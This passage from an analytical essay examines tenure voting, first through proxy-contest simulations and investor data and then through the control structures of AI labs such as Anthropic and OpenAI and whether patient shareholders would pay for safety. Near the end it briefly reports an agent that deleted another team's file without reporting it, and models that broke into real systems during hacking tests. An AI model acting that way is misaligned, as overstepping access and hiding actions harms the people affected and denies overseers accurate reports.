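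ISS then recommends one side, and each group casts all its votes for one side. Small investors support the managers 75% of the time. If ISS backs the dissident, long-term funds that follow ISS support the managers about 7% of the time on average, while long-term funds that decide for themselves do so about 44% of the time. Short-term funds are 30% less likely to support the managers than long-term funds of the same kind. The model adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of votes in which the managers win to get their overall chance of winning.

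The table gives the managers' chance of winning when ISS backs the dissident. Each figure is an average over different splits of the long-term funds' shares between ISS's followers and the independent funds.

| Managers' stake | Long-term funds' stake | One vote per share | Three votes for long-held shares | Ten votes for long-held shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 42% | 62% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 47% | 48% |
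| 30% | 40% | 42% | 47% | 48% |
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 36% | 43% |
| 20% | 30% | 23% | 38% | 44% |
| 20% | 40% | 27% | 40% | 44% |

Edelman and colleagues conclude that tenure voting ensures control for managers who keep at least 20% to 30% of the shares. Columbia Business School's *The Case for Tenure Voting* (2019) repeats this and adds that it holds even if managers lose the support of ISS. But in the results, managers are certain to win in only one of the twelve cases with tenure voting, where they cast a majority of the votes (300 of 559). Tenure voting improves their odds in every case, such as from 27% to 44%, but they are still more likely to lose than to win in ten of the twelve.

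Managers with a 30% stake hardly need tenure voting when ISS supports them, because they already win at least 91% of the time under one share, one vote. With tenure voting, they win at least 97% of the time.

### Where the threshold lies

Raising the multiple from three to ten barely helps managers if long-term funds own 30% or 40% of the company, because the funds' votes multiply too. Managers with a 30% stake then usually need support from one of the two long-term groups, and the chance that at least one will back them is about 48%.

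This result depends heavily on treating each group as a single voter. Real funds that decide for themselves would split between supporting and opposing the managers. Suppose each fund votes separately but with the same probabilities as before, and long-term funds own 40% of the company, divided equally between ISS's followers and the independent funds. To expect half the votes, managers opposed by ISS would then need about 31% of the shares under one share, one vote, about 25% if long-held shares carried three votes each, and about 21% if they carried ten. If long-term funds owned only 20% of the company, managers would need about 20% with three votes per long-held share and about 13% with ten.

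A stake of 20% to 30% is a reasonable guide to where managers start to win contests in which ISS opposes them, at least when long-term funds own a lot of the company. Managers with larger stakes can still lose.

Managers lose much of the protection if they sell shares. When long-term funds own 20%, managers who reduce their stake from 30% to 20% see their chance of winning fall from 62% to 36% with three votes per share, and from 100% to 43% with ten. Other defences can make up for some of this. If the board has three classes, a challenger must win two annual elections to take control. Managers with a 44% chance of winning each election then have a 69% chance of keeping control, while those with a 27% chance of winning each have a 47% chance. These figures treat the elections as independent, which overstates the protection because mostly the same investors vote both times.

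### Managers with 3%

If managers own 3% of the shares, long-term funds own 21%, and both get ten votes per share, the managers cast only 30 of every 316 votes and the funds cast 210. The outcome then depends on which long-term funds the company has.

If funds that follow ISS own 20 of those 21 percentage points, they have a majority of the votes by themselves, so ISS in effect chooses the board. Tenure voting raises the managers' chance of winning against ISS's advice from 4% under one share, one vote to 7%, and their chance of winning with its support from 75% to 93%.

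If ISS's followers own only five points and independent funds own the other sixteen, the independent funds have the majority. The managers' chance of winning against ISS then rises from 13% to 44% at ten votes per share, but only to 18% at three. The 44% is the probability Edelman and colleagues assigned to the independent funds supporting managers as a group. If those funds voted separately, the managers would get about 39% of all votes on average and would nearly always lose.

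When managers hold only small stakes, tenure voting mostly moves power from recent buyers to long-term funds and the firms that advise them. Supporters who want patient investors to have more say may welcome that, but it gives these managers little protection if they pursue an unpopular long-term plan.

### How long investors hold their shares

The fraction of a company that long-term funds own therefore matters a great deal. Edelman and colleagues estimated it from quarterly reports filed between 1990 and 2015 by institutions managing more than $100 million of American shares. They took the smaller of each institution's purchases and sales in a quarter, divided it by the average size of its portfolio, and converted the result to a yearly turnover rate. A rate of 33% implies that the institution holds a share for about three years.

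| Type of investor | Average yearly turnover | Implied holding period |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | 133% | 9 months |
| Mutual funds | 64% | 1.6 years |
| Insurance companies | 43% | 2.3 years |
| Pension funds | 32% | 3.1 years |
| Banks and trusts | 28% | 3.6 years |
| Endowments and foundations | 27% | 3.7 years |

The true periods are somewhat shorter, because quarterly reports miss shares that a fund buys and sells within the same quarter. Such trades make up about a fifth of a typical mutual fund's trading. Holding periods also vary widely within each type. The median hedge fund had a turnover of 87%, so it held shares for slightly over a year.

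Average annual trading rose from about 50% of a company's shares in the early 1980s to about 300% by the mid-2010s, even though large shareholders slowed their trading after 2008.

The two estimates given earlier for long-term investors' share of the average company were under 20% and 50% to 60%. The higher one is probably closer for a large company, because the lower one treats every mutual fund as a medium-term holder, including index funds that rarely sell. The higher estimate also suggests more long-term ownership than the simulation allows for. If long-term funds own half the company, and both they and the managers receive ten votes per share, managers with 30% of the shares cast only about 37% of the votes.

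### Funds that never collect their votes

Edelman and colleagues assume that every long-term fund receives its extra votes. But at Aflac, owners of only 4.5% of the shares had claimed their extra votes through a broker, and few Italian institutions registered for theirs. When funds don't register, managers are much safer than the simulation suggests.

Managers have an outright majority, however everyone else votes, if their share of the company is greater than:

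(1 + (*m* − 1) × *L*) ÷ (*m* + 1)

Here *m* is the vote multiple and *L* is the fraction of the company's shares that other holders own with extra votes.

| Shares other holders own with extra votes | Managers' stake needed at three votes | Managers' stake needed at ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 35% | 25.5% |
| 40% | 45% | 41.8% |

At a multiple of ten, managers need more than four times as large a stake to make sure they can't be outvoted when funds register 40% of the shares as when no fund registers. A company that makes registration difficult therefore protects its managers, whether or not it intends to.

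Managers are also more likely to win if long-term funds sell their shares. The simulation keeps each group's shareholding fixed, but in France, foreign institutions sold shares in companies whose dominant owner gained double votes. If long-term funds cut their stake from 40% to 20% by selling to short-term investors, managers with 30% of the shares and three votes per share have a 62% chance of winning against ISS, up from 47%.

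### How index funds vote now

Edelman and colleagues put most passive long-term investors, such as index funds, in the group that follows ISS. They also assume that these funds have no bias for or against managers. Recent votes suggest that the largest index funds lean strongly towards managers.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together own about 20% of the American stock market, according to *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025). Diligent Market Intelligence's *Investor Stewardship 2025* (2025) counts their votes in eleven contests at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, in the year to June 2025. Dissidents put forward 35 candidates, of whom BlackRock supported five, State Street four and Vanguard three.

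Dissidents still won at least some of what they wanted in five of the seven contests that Diligent examined more closely. In the two contests that the boards won, all three index-fund managers fully supported the board. Tenure voting could have helped some of the other boards win by giving these large, patient and mostly loyal shareholders more votes, provided they registered. Company managers with small stakes might then be safer than the simulation predicts, but only while those three firms continued to support them.

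Those firms' votes may become less predictable. Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Trends*, report that each firm has split its voting staff into two independent teams, partly in response to political and regulatory pressure. In their experience advising companies, the two teams often still vote the same way. The three firms also let some investors in their funds choose how to vote, but most of those investors don't use the option or choose to follow the firm's own team.

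The funds could also stop voting. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirms that an index fund and the firm managing it may agree that the firm will not vote, or will always abstain, even in a contested board election. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reported the guidance on December 2.

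If index funds abstained, managers would benefit more under tenure voting than under one share, one vote. Suppose managers, index funds and other long-term holders each own 20% of a company, and short-term holders own 40%. If the index funds abstain, the managers' share of the votes cast rises from 20% to 25% under one share, one vote. It rises from 27% to 38% if long-held shares carry three votes, and from 31% to 45% if they carry ten.

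Another proposal would make index funds split their votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so if 60% of the other votes supported a candidate, 60% of the index funds' votes would too. In a contest for board seats, the winner would be the same as if the index funds had abstained, because each side's votes grow by the same proportion. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026), in *Mirror Voting*, calculate that mirror voting would have changed only 12 of 644,954 results at American companies between 2005 and 2025. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mirror Voting*, none of the 12 was a board election, even though index funds cast about a quarter of the votes at the largest companies.

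This suggests index funds have rarely decided elections so far. But most of those votes were routine and one-sided, and the calculation uses companies' actual vote counts. Index funds would decide more of the close contests if they had three or ten votes per share.

### Whether ISS still decides

ISS remains important, but fewer investors follow it automatically than the simulation's two groups of ISS followers might suggest. About a quarter of mutual funds leave their voting entirely to ISS's recommendations, according to ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor*. ISS's recommendation can also differ from fund to fund. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) finds, using data from a major proxy adviser, that 80% of funds receive advice tailored to their own policies. ECGI's *Custom Proxy Advice and the Architecture of Shareholder Voice* reports that the tailored advice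 differs from the standard version on more than 20% of ballots.

Crozier and colleagues report that two large investors, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, have replaced outside advisers' recommendations with their own systems. They also report that Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival, will stop issuing a standard set of recommendations in 2027.

It isn't clear that ISS has lost influence as a result. *Staying Alive* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) compares votes at large American companies in the first half of 2026 with those a year earlier. In many categories, the gap in support between proposals that ISS favoured and those it opposed grew. The gap narrowed for uncontested board elections, as Morrison (2026) notes in *ISS Maintains Influence on 2026 Voting Outcomes*. *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) finds that proxy advisers'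 influence on votes on executive pay has declined slowly over several years.

These comparisons can't separate ISS's influence from its judgement. If ISS opposes only the worst proposals, investors will reject those more often even if nobody reads its advice. The comparisons also provide little evidence about contested elections, where investors have more at stake and more reason to study the candidates themselves.

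### Fights that end before the vote

The simulation begins with a contest already under way, but few challenges get that far. Crozier and colleagues count only one contest for board seats that reached a vote by June 1, 2026 at American companies worth at least $250 million, and the challenger won it. Another six ended in settlements, five of which gave the challenger at least one seat.

Tenure voting could therefore matter most by deterring contests before they reach a vote. Suppose a contest would cost a dissident $5 million and winning would be worth $8 million. If the managers have a 27% chance of winning, the dissident's expected winnings are $5.84 million, which is enough to justify the contest. If tenure voting raises the managers' chance to 44%, the expected winnings fall to $4.48 million, which is less than the contest would cost. A modest change in the odds could then deter that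 challenger altogether, or at least let managers settle by conceding fewer board seats.

J.M. Smucker, one of the twelve American companies that adopted tenure voting, agreed in February 2026 to add two independent directors after pressure from the activist fund Elliott. This case is a weak test of whether tenure voting deters activists, because Smucker's long-held shares carried ten votes each only on certain decisions when Berger and colleagues described them.

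Some challengers are long-term shareholders, although Edelman and colleagues assume the dissident has only one vote per share. Crozier and colleagues describe how Broadwood Partners, which had invested in the lens maker STAAR Surgical for 30 years and owned 27.5% of it, opposed the company's sale in January 2026. The sale failed to win enough votes, and Broadwood also threatened to remove three directors. Tenure voting would have strengthened a challenger like Broadwood if it had registered its shares.

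Small investors could become a more reliable defence. Ahmadi reports in *2026 Proxy Season* that ExxonMobil now lets them give a standing instruction to vote with the board. About 75% of the shares that small investors owned in ExxonMobil went unvoted at its 2025 meeting, so the board could gain many votes. Only one other company had copied the programme by June 2026, but a company that combined it with tenure voting could protect managers who owned less than the simulation suggests they need.

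### What managers would do with the protection

Edelman and colleagues simulate whether managers keep their jobs, but not what they do next. A chief executive whose chance of surviving a contest rises from 27% to 44% might keep a ten-year research project that investors want to cancel, or might make a wasteful acquisition.

Managers who must keep a large stake arguably have a financial reason to behave well. A manager with 20% of a company loses 20 cents of every dollar of value that a bad decision destroys, while a founder who controls a dual-class company with 9.1% of its shares loses about nine cents.

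That is a good reason for investors to prefer tenure voting to dual-class shares, but the incentive covers only losses in the company's value. Managers bear none of the harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it. Large funds with extra votes may not press managers to prevent such harm either. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals on environmental and social issues fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, and that the ten largest fund managers sided with company managers more often than the next forty did.

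## Who controls AI labs now, and what would tenure voting change?

The largest American AI labs already protect the people who run them more strongly than tenure voting would. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 with a rule that gives its seven founders a majority of the general shareholder vote however few shares they own, while a separate trust elects most of its directors. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the whole board. Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta don't give shareholders more votes for holding their shares longer, so the effect of tenure voting on an AI lab has to be calculated. Anthropic's listing has made enough of its ownership public to try to calculate it.

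### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

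| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

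The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares exist. Anthropic can therefore raise any amount of money by selling stock without weakening the founders' voting control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the company's warning that Class A shareholders usually can't change the result of a vote.

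The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A few weeks before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and outside investors with preferred shares elected one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders can now fill all three of those seats.

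While Anthropic was preparing to list, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted the founders' new extra votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. Supporters of tenure voting usually make the same argument, but Anthropic chose a method that doesn't require the founders to keep a large stake.

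Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 each and sold 980 million at $83, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose figures Lichtenberg cites, has compared technology companies that listed from 1980 onwards with similar companies. In the three years after listing, those with several classes of stock returned about 19 percentage points more than their peers, and those with one class returned 2.4 points less. The extra votes may not have caused the higher returns, since the founders of the most promising companies can probably demand the most votes. But those founders have little reason to settle for tenure voting.

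### Who can overrule the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. One seat was empty when the company listed. The four trustees were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

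Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, but must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders also helped choose the first trustees (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company or replace directors who disagreed. Stokel-Walker found Anthropic's filing unclear about who has the final say on such a release. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer he interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board.

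Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them. The employees' Class E shares vote on what Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls "specified protections". In Anthropic's pre-listing charter, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust, and even converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. But he assumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust under its own agreement, which was private at the time.

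Giving employees a say could protect the trust, since many of them may have joined Anthropic because of its mission, but it could also work against the trust. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the dispute was about a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not AI safety, but the episode showed that employees can defeat a board that has the legal right to act.

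### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, so five would have to leave. The founders' control has no end date, and selling shares barely affects it. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

The founders lose control of a vote if most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes are then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so whichever side wins among Class A holders wins the whole vote. The proposal to make index funds copy other shareholders' votes works the same way.

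Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will decide general matters, including who fills the three seats that the trust doesn't control. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, so Class A holders won't be able to replace those directors quickly. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

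If Anthropic had replaced the Class F share with tenure voting but kept the trust, the extra votes would have influenced mergers, other general questions and three of the seven board seats, which is less than a majority. Tenure voting could decide who controls the company only if it replaced the trust as well.

### OpenAI and the other labs

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of it, and an agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation appoint and remove every director. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

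The people who hold these powers may not want to use them. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not. Unless the committee intervenes, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI submitted a confidential filing for a share sale in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). The company had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while" (*Anthropic IPO Preview*). If OpenAI lists with its present structure, shareholders will not elect any directors, so extra votes for long-held shares could affect only other shareholder votes.

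A foundation that never sells would gain from tenure voting if it ever had to rely on ordinary shares. With 26% of the company and ten votes per long-held share, it would cast 77.8% of the votes if nobody else qualified, and even three votes per long-held share would give it a bare majority of 51.3%. But if holders of 95% of the shares qualified, including the foundation, its ten votes per share would give it only 27.2% of the total. OpenAI's foundation currently controls the whole board regardless of what other investors do.

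SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, all have dual-class shares. Alphabet's founders and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hold shares with ten votes each. According to a headline beside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta created another class of stock after Zuckerberg told its directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions.

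Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's shares carry one vote each, while MiniMax's leaders hold shares that carry ten. Under Hong Kong's listing rules, holders lose these extra votes if they leave the board, so the votes depend on having a board seat rather than on how long someone has owned the shares.

Of these labs, Anthropic has come closest to a tenure rule, with a clause in its trust agreement. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said that groups of shareholders could enforce the agreement if they had owned enough of the company for long enough. The clause gave these shareholders no extra votes.

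Of these American labs, only OpenAI could still adopt tenure voting easily, because the stock exchanges' policy applies to companies that have already listed.

### How much of Anthropic the founders own

Press reports can give the impression that Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company. According to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), each founder has between 237 million and 241 million shares. Together they have about 1.67 billion shares, which were worth about $139 billion at the offering price of $83. That is 9.3% of the $1.5 trillion that most reports gave as the company's value.

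That valuation includes shares that don't exist yet. Bercea explains that it assumes 18.14 billion shares, counting employees' options and other commitments, whereas only 13.22 billion were due to be outstanding after the offering. The founders own 12.6% of the smaller number, the figure that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) also gives, and 9.2% of the larger one. Only shares that exist can vote, so 12.6% is the right starting point. It will drift towards 9.2% as Anthropic issues the promised shares, assuming that none go to the founders. (The banks that ran the offering also bought 147 million extra shares, which lowers the 12.6% by about a tenth of a point.)

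Many of Anthropic's existing shares have no vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Amazon holds 1.94 billion shares and Google 1.77 billion, all in Class N, which has no vote. The founders own 17.6% of the remaining 9.51 billion shares. Their share of the voting stock is a little higher, because several chipmakers and Anthropic's own charitable fund also hold Class N shares.

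Those ordinary shares also currently give the founders about nine percentage points of the 49.9% of the general vote that belongs to Class A. If the founders all vote the same way, they cast about 59% of the general vote.

### If long-held shares had ten votes

Suppose Anthropic had no Class F share and gave ten votes to each long-held share, as most of the American plans did. The table shows the percentage of the general vote the founders would have, first with every existing share voting, then without Amazon's and Google's shares, and finally with every promised share issued and voting.

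| Founders' share of the votes | All existing shares | Without Amazon and Google | With promised shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 12.6% | 17.6% | 9.2% |
| Ten votes, only the founders qualify | 59.0% | 68.1% | 50.3% |
| Ten votes, holders of 95% of the shares qualify | 13.2% | 18.4% | 9.6% |
| Three votes, only the founders qualify | 30.2% | 39.1% | 23.3% |
| Ten votes, only the founders qualify, after giving away 80% of their shares | 20.5% | 26.7% | 15.8% |

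The same rule could give the founders a large majority or almost nothing. Their stake is below the 20% to 30% at which managers start to win contests under tenure voting, so they would depend on other shareholders failing to qualify for extra votes. If every existing share voted, the founders would lose their majority once other holders had earned ten votes per share on 4.3% of the company's shares. If Amazon's and Google's shares did not vote, the threshold would be 10.4% of the shares that did.

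Some investors would fail to qualify. People who bought in the offering used brokers such as Charles Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood, so their shares are probably in street name and they may never claim the extra votes. But early investors and employees received their shares directly from Anthropic, so the company should have a record of how long they have held them. Many of them might therefore qualify alongside the founders soon after a listing, though their number would fall as they sold.

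A lab that incorporated and listed in France would by default come under a milder rule, which gives double votes to long-term registered shareholders. If founders held 12.6% of the shares, as Anthropic's do, and nobody else registered, they would have 22.4% of the votes, or 29.9% if partners with holdings like Amazon's and Google's also had no votes, so they would still need allies to win a vote.

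### Patient investors who are also rivals

Amazon and Google are among the most patient investors Anthropic has. They have put in about $51 billion between them, and each owns more of the company than all seven founders combined. If their shares could vote and earned ten votes each along with the founders', the result would be:

| Holder | Share of the company | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
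| Amazon | 14.6% | 31.4% |
| Google | 13.4% | 28.8% |
| The seven founders | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Everyone else | 59.4% | 12.8% |

Amazon and Google together would have 60% of the votes. Both rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models to their own customers, and sell AI models that compete with them. Anthropic says in its filing that such partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or reduce.

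Supporters of tenure voting expect long-term shareholders to care about a company's distant future. Amazon may well care about Anthropic's, but partly because it rents computing to Anthropic and competes with it, and a rule based only on holding periods doesn't distinguish between these motives. A long-term shareholder that supplies chips might prefer that a lab train larger models sooner. Anthropic avoided this problem by giving its partners non-voting shares, and a company with tenure voting could do the same.

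The votes would return if Amazon and Google sold their shares, because a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when an unrelated investor buys it. If both companies sold everything and only the founders had ten votes per share, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 68.1% to 59.0%. Under one share, one vote, it would fall from 17.6% to 12.6%.

Partners without votes still have influence. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. A voting rule can't protect the safety budget from commitments of this size. Sales through the big cloud companies brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing, though Zinner notes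 that this doesn't mean any supplier has used its contract to apply pressure.

### Does time before the listing count?

A tenure plan has to set when the waiting period starts, and at a young company this may matter more than the number of votes. Europcar started the waiting period for all shareholders on the day it listed. If Anthropic had done the same, the founders would have had no voting advantage over the public for at least two years. They would have held 17.6% of the general vote at listing, instead of the 50.1% they chose.

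The American companies that adopted tenure voting when they went public immediately gave the extra votes to every existing share. Doing the same at Anthropic would have given the founders 19.4% of the votes on the first day, again leaving out Amazon and Google. Other early investors and employees would have had nearly all the rest. People who bought in the offering would have owned 10.3% of the voting shares but had only 1.1% of the votes.

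The founders' share would then have risen as the others sold. Agreements with the banks restrict sales by existing holders, and these restrictions end in stages, the last in November 2027. If half of the other old voting shares were sold, the founders would have about 30% of the votes. They would reach a majority once about 86% had been sold, if they kept all their own shares and no buyer had completed the waiting period.

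A plan could also count the time each owner had held shares before the listing. This rule would treat all owners alike on paper, but with a four-year waiting period it would favour the founders most. They started Anthropic in 2021, so shares they had held since then would qualify at once. The venture capital firm Lightspeed, which led a funding round in March 2025, would wait until 2029 for the extra votes on shares it bought then. Most employees would also have to wait, because Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by September 2026. The only outsiders to qualify on the first day would be those who had bought before late 2022 and kept their shares. The founders could therefore start with a majority of the votes, or close to one.

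### Giving the shares away

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropic causes. The pledges are not legally binding. If the founders fulfilled them under the present structure, they would lose the ordinary votes on those shares, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote. Together with their remaining shares, it would give them about 52% of the vote while they owned 2.5% of the company, a wedge of about 49 percentage points between votes and ownership.

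Under tenure voting, the founders would lose control if they kept their pledges. Even with ten votes for each remaining share, they would have at most 20.5% of the votes, or 26.7% if Amazon's and Google's shares are excluded. A founder who believed that the lab's safety work depended on staying in charge would have a reason to postpone giving.

The charities might gain control instead. If they kept all the donated shares until each carried ten votes, and no other outsider qualified, they would cast 54.5% of the votes that remain once Amazon and Google are excluded. The founders would have 13.6%. Charities usually need to sell shares to pay for their work, though, and every share they sold would go back to one vote. Control could pass to organisations that care about AI safety or to ones that have never thought about it, depending on which received the gifts.

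These problems arise because tenure voting forces people who want control to keep a large stake. The Class F share removes this check on founders, but it also lets them give away their wealth without handing control of the company to someone else.

### The waiting period and the AI forecasts

Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading would earn extra votes in November 2028 under a two-year waiting period, November 2029 under three years and November 2030 under four. If Anthropic held its annual meetings in the spring, as many American companies do, the shareholder could in each case first use the extra votes to elect directors the following spring.

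The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the most important decisions to come sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve its successors, which the company says it must do to keep up with its rivals.

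Long waiting periods do little harm at a family company that makes machine tools, where shareholders will face similar choices in ten years. An AI lab may make all its decisions about how long to test a system that can do its own research before any new investor has earned a second vote. If the waiting period started at the listing, tenure voting would have no effect on those decisions. If earlier ownership counted, founders and early investors would have extra votes in 2027, but public investors would not.

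Shortening the wait to one year would bring the first extra votes forward to November 2027, which is still late on this forecast. It would also reward investors for holding shares only slightly longer than many hedge funds already do. But a lab choosing its charter today doesn't know whether the forecast is right. If such systems take until the late 2030s, patient outsiders would have time to earn extra votes and use them in several elections.

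## Would more patient shareholders pay for more AI safety?

Giving patient outside shareholders more votes protects safety spending only if they support it. That depends on how much of the harm from an unsafe AI system the lab itself would have to pay for.

### Two projects that each cost 100

Some safety work protects the lab's own business. Guarding a model's weights (the numbers it learns during training) stops thieves from copying the lab's most valuable product. Training agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) not to cheat makes them more reliable for customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A customer who lost that file might switch to a rival.

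Other safety work mostly protects people who are neither the lab's customers nor its shareholders. If a lab stops someone from using its model to design a biological weapon, most of the people it saves will never know that it protected them.

Suppose two safety projects each cost a lab 100 now. The first prevents lawsuits and keeps customers' trust, which saves the lab 40 a year in years 3 to 6. The second saves the lab only 10 a year over the same period, but also prevents 75 a year of harm to other people. The value of the savings today depends on the owner's discount rate, which is the yearly return the owner wants for waiting. At 10%, a payment of 110 next year is worth 100 now.

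| Discount rate | Value to the lab of the first project | Value to the lab of the second project | Share of the outside harm the owner must bear before the second project pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 10% | 105 | 26 | 38% |
| 20% | 72 | 18 | 61% |

The first project is worth its cost to an owner who wants a return below about 11% a year. An owner who wants 10% would approve it and an owner who wants 20% would reject it, so moving votes to the more patient owner could save the project. The second project returns 40 in total, so even an owner who didn't mind waiting at all would lose 60 on it, although it prevents three times as much harm as it costs.

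Tenure voting may not pick out the owners with low discount rates. An investor can hold a lab's shares for ten years and still require a 20% annual return because the lab might fail. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company has more reason to worry about failure than a trader with a diversified portfolio.

Patience would affect the decision on the second project if the lab had to pay for some of the harm. If courts made it pay for 40% of the harm, the project would save the lab another 30 a year and become identical to the first one. An owner who wanted a 10% return would then approve it, while an owner who wanted 20% would still refuse.

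For the worst accidents, though, no court could make a lab pay that much. A lab worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay at most a tenth of it, which is too little to justify the second project even at a discount rate of zero. Insurance would not cover the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

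An AI lab may or may not have to pay for smaller accidents. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, the document it gave investors before listing, that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information. If the victims sue or customers leave, Anthropic loses money, and a patient shareholder has a reason to prevent the next accident. Otherwise, the victims bear the losses.

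A prospectus is a poor guide to harm that only outsiders bear, because companies write it to warn investors that they could lose money. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

### Shareholders who own everything else

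A lab's largest shareholders usually own far more than the lab. An index fund, for example, holds shares in nearly every big listed company. If criminals use a lab's model to attack a bank, the fund loses money on the bank, whether or not a court makes the lab pay. Extra votes for such a fund might therefore protect outsiders as well as the lab.

The percentages in the table also apply to this fund. If it owns 5% of every listed company, it bears 5 of the project's cost of 100 and 5% of any harm to listed companies. At a discount rate of 10%, it should support the second project if more than 38% of the outside harm would fall on companies it holds shares in.

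The fund may also lose less than other shareholders when a lab is careful. If a lab delays a model, some of its lost sales go to rivals the fund also owns shares in. If half the project's cost consists of sales lost to these rivals, the threshold falls from 38% to 12%.

Much of the harm people fear from AI would fall on individuals rather than companies. If an old man loses his savings to a convincing fake voice, no company's share price falls.

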